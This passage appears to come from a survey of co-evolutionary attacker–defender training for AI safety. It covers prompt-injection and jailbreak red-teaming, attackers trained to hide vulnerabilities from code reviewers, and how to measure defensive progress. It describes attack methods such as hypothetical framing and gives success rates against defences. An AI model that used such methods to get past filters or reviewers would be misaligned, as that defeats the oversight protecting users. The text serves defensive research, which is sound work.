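Researchers in evolutionary computing have studied such cycles since the 1990s. Their coevolutionary algorithms breed two competing populations, such as simulated predators and prey, and favour the individuals that do best against the other side. A rising score against current opponents is hard to interpret, because the opponents change too.

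*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which compares several of these algorithms, uses Miconi's distinction between three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress against all possible opponents. For a patched defence, stopping the newest attack is local progress, and passing the regression suite is evidence of historical progress. The Go program that Tseng and colleagues patched nine times made historical progress, but new attackers could still beat it.

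In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a test for historical progress. After a run, the researcher pits the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations and plots the results. If there is a cycle, the plot shows individuals losing to opponents that their ancestors could beat. A later version adds opponents from future generations, which gives some indication of global progress. Opponents that evolved in separate runs give a better estimate, since they never had any contact with the individual's own opponents.

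Counting victories can still give the wrong ranking. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents but loses to one that beats 498. Its remedy is Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament, in which a new strategy joins the list of dominant strategies only if it beats every strategy already on it. In rock-paper-scissors, if rock joins first, paper can join by beating it. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it can't join, and the list stays at two however long play continues.

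Training can also discourage cycles. Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame" stores the best individual from each generation and tests new individuals against opponents drawn at random from this archive. In the 2025 comparison, each evaluation used ten opponents. If the archive holds 1,000, any given opponent has only a 1% chance of being drawn in each evaluation. If only one old opponent can exploit a weakness that has reopened, it will take about 100 evaluations on average to appear. A developer with enough compute to run the whole archive each time avoids this delay.

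Another algorithm keeps its archive small by removing opponents that do no better than some other opponent at any stage of the run. Its original version assumed a strict ranking, in which anything that beats a strong opponent also beats the weaker ones, so the researchers had to change it for predators and prey. Deleting old attacks from a regression suite because newer ones seem stronger relies on the same assumption.

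Training against an archive of old opponents directly rewards historical progress, which is improvement against those opponents. It rewards global progress, which is improvement that also holds against later opponents, only if the individual learns something general. In some earlier experiments, individuals evolved with a hall of fame lost to individuals evolved without one. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) measured both kinds of progress in simulated predators and prey. A plain algorithm produced neither. With one improved algorithm, historical progress lasted until generation 140,000 on both sides, but global progress, measured against opponents from generation 150,000, stopped tens of thousands of generations earlier, at 90,000 for predators and 110,000 for prey. Small later gains might have gone undetected because there were only five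 runs per algorithm.

The best method in the 2025 comparison has no archive. It keeps 80 individuals on each side, trains copies of ten of them against ten opponents for 20 generations, and then tests the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy survives only if it does better than one of the existing individuals in this test. All four algorithms made global progress in the long run, but this one did so most consistently. Similarly, a developer could reject any patch that works only on the attacks used to make it.

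### Training attackers and defenders together

Recent experiments with language models compare a defender that faces an evolving attacker with one that faces a frozen attacker. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one group of models to hide known security weaknesses in changes to a program and another group to review the changes. An attack counted only if the changed program still passed its tests and a real exploit worked on it.

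The researchers scored the reviewers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable changes flagged and the share of safe changes accepted, so guessing gives 50%. On four applications absent from training, a reviewer that had only studied public examples scored 59.3%. Further training raised the score to 60.8% when the attacker was frozen and to 64.8% when the attackers evolved. The gain was therefore 1.5 points with a frozen attacker and 5.5 with evolving ones, although the paper concludes that it vanishes with a frozen attacker.

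The attackers' success rate against the current reviewers stayed near 14% for all 1,000 training steps, even though both sides improved. Against the original reviewers, the attackers' success rate rose from 19% to 37%, and the reviewers' accuracy against the original attacker rose from 62% to 89%. A developer who looked only at results against current opponents might have thought that training had stalled.

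Pahwa and colleagues also tested saved attackers against saved reviewers. Later reviewers generally stopped earlier attackers better, and later attackers got past earlier reviewers more often, which is evidence of historical progress on both sides. Some pairings departed from this pattern by more than chance would explain, so certain versions may have specialised against certain opponents. However, noise can make such a table appear to contain cycles. With 120 attempts per pairing, noise alone would make about 14 of the 15 pairs of reviewers look incomparable, with each reviewer ahead of the other against at least one attacker. Pahwa and colleagues therefore chose not to report that count.

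In *CoDeL*, the defence against prompt injection described earlier, only the evolving attacker could still succeed by the end of training, which made training on fixed attacks look better than it was. The defender had little left to learn from the fixed set after three rounds. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the defender trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% of the time against the one trained on evolving attacks.

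Freezing the defender instead shows how much an attacker can learn. In *CoDeL*, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2% when the defender stopped changing. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* found the same pattern with models that accept images. Against a fixed defender, the starting attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time on one benchmark, and five generations of evolution raised this to a peak of 62.7% to 78.6%, depending on which language model rewrote the attacks. These peaks slightly overstate the attackers' success, because each is the best result from several generations of only 60 attacks. Even so, a defence that works against today's attacker can't be relied on to keep working if it stops changing.

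### Attackers that stop exploring

The coverage theorem requires the attacker to keep some chance of finding every attack that still works. Reinforcement learning can undermine this condition, because it rewards an attacker for repeating what succeeds.

Tava (2026) measured the effect in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each iteration, a language model rewarded only for success wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. In one run, the defender received a patch after every second iteration, and in another it stayed frozen. To measure diversity, Tava converted the attacks on each request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the average distance between them. The table gives this distance as a share of its value before training.

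| Iteration | Defender patched | Defender frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89.1% | 49.6% |
| 24 | 55.2% | 51.9% |

Patching the defender appears to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. The timing is uncertain because Tava ran each condition only once, and the two runs already differed by 16 percentage points after two iterations, before the first patch. The narrowing itself is better supported, since it also occurred in a third run with smaller attacker updates and in three earlier runs. Longer attacks account for only part of the measured decline.

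By the end of the run with a patched defender, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. The attacker's success rate against the original defender had also risen from 4% to 84%, so anyone judging it by that rate would have missed how little variety remained.

Tava suspects that the reward starts a feedback loop. New attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than others, so training would make them more common in the next round. The experiment did not test this explanation directly by changing the reward.

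The narrowing also affects the patches. In the first six rounds, the share of the defender's attack examples that presented the request as hypothetical rose from 16% to 56%. Patching with these examples trains the defender less on other attacks and so does less to preserve its protection against them. An old attack could then start working again just when the attacker has stopped trying it.

An attacker's memory can have a similar effect. The attacker in *CoDeL* records which branches of its search have succeeded and carries this record from round to round as the defender changes. This saves effort on attacks that the defender has learned to refuse. But if a patch makes one of these attacks work again, the attacker will be slower to retry it because of the recorded failures. Replaying stored attacks separately would avoid this problem.

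Some methods try to preserve variety. Pahwa and colleagues train four attackers and four reviewers, and regularly replace the weakest member of each group, taking into account how different it is from the others. Without this selection, the variety of ways the attackers hid weaknesses fell from 5.4 to 3.2 on a six-point scale, and the reviewers' accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the test covers only kinds of weakness chosen before training, so it can't show what other kinds the attackers missed.

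### Why a falling attack success rate is ambiguous

When attacker and defender train together, a falling attack success rate can mean that the defender has improved, or that the attacker has become weaker or stopped exploring. In both of the made-up histories below, the current attacker's success rate against the current defender falls from 40% in round 1 to 10% in round 5.

| Match | If the defender improved | If the attacker weakened |
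|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacker against round 1 defender | 40% | 40% |
| Round 5 attacker against round 5 defender | 10% | 10% |
| Round 1 attacker against round 5 defender | 8% | 39% |
| Round 5 attacker against round 1 defender | 45% | 11% |

The last two rows distinguish the explanations. Both sides can also change at once, as they did in *Peer Pressure*, so running both matches is worthwhile. To do this, the developer needs saved copies of the old versions of both sides.

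An outside opponent is another useful reference point. When Pahwa and colleagues trained jailbreak attackers with their method, the attackers' success rate against WildGuard, a published filter that did not change, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The filter trained alongside the attackers let through only 9.3% of the same prompts. The rise against WildGuard shows that this low rate was not due to weak attackers. A newly trained attacker is still necessary because saved and outside opponents may share the same blind spots.

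Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose scoring every attacker against all defenders and every defender against all attackers. This makes it harder to do well by specialising against one rival. The number of matches grows quickly with population size, and 50 attackers and 50 defenders need 2,500 per generation. They consider it an open question whether such training still converges when many independent groups of attackers and defenders change on different schedules.

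A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence under test. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built a testing platform that sends each attack to the underlying model even when the defence blocks it, then scores the model's answer without delivering it, to show whether the attack would have worked. The platform also records whether the defence or the model itself stopped each attack. In one run, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect record over 30 rounds, but only because the model itself refused all 30 requests; the defence blocked none. In another test, a different defence blocked all six attacks itself.
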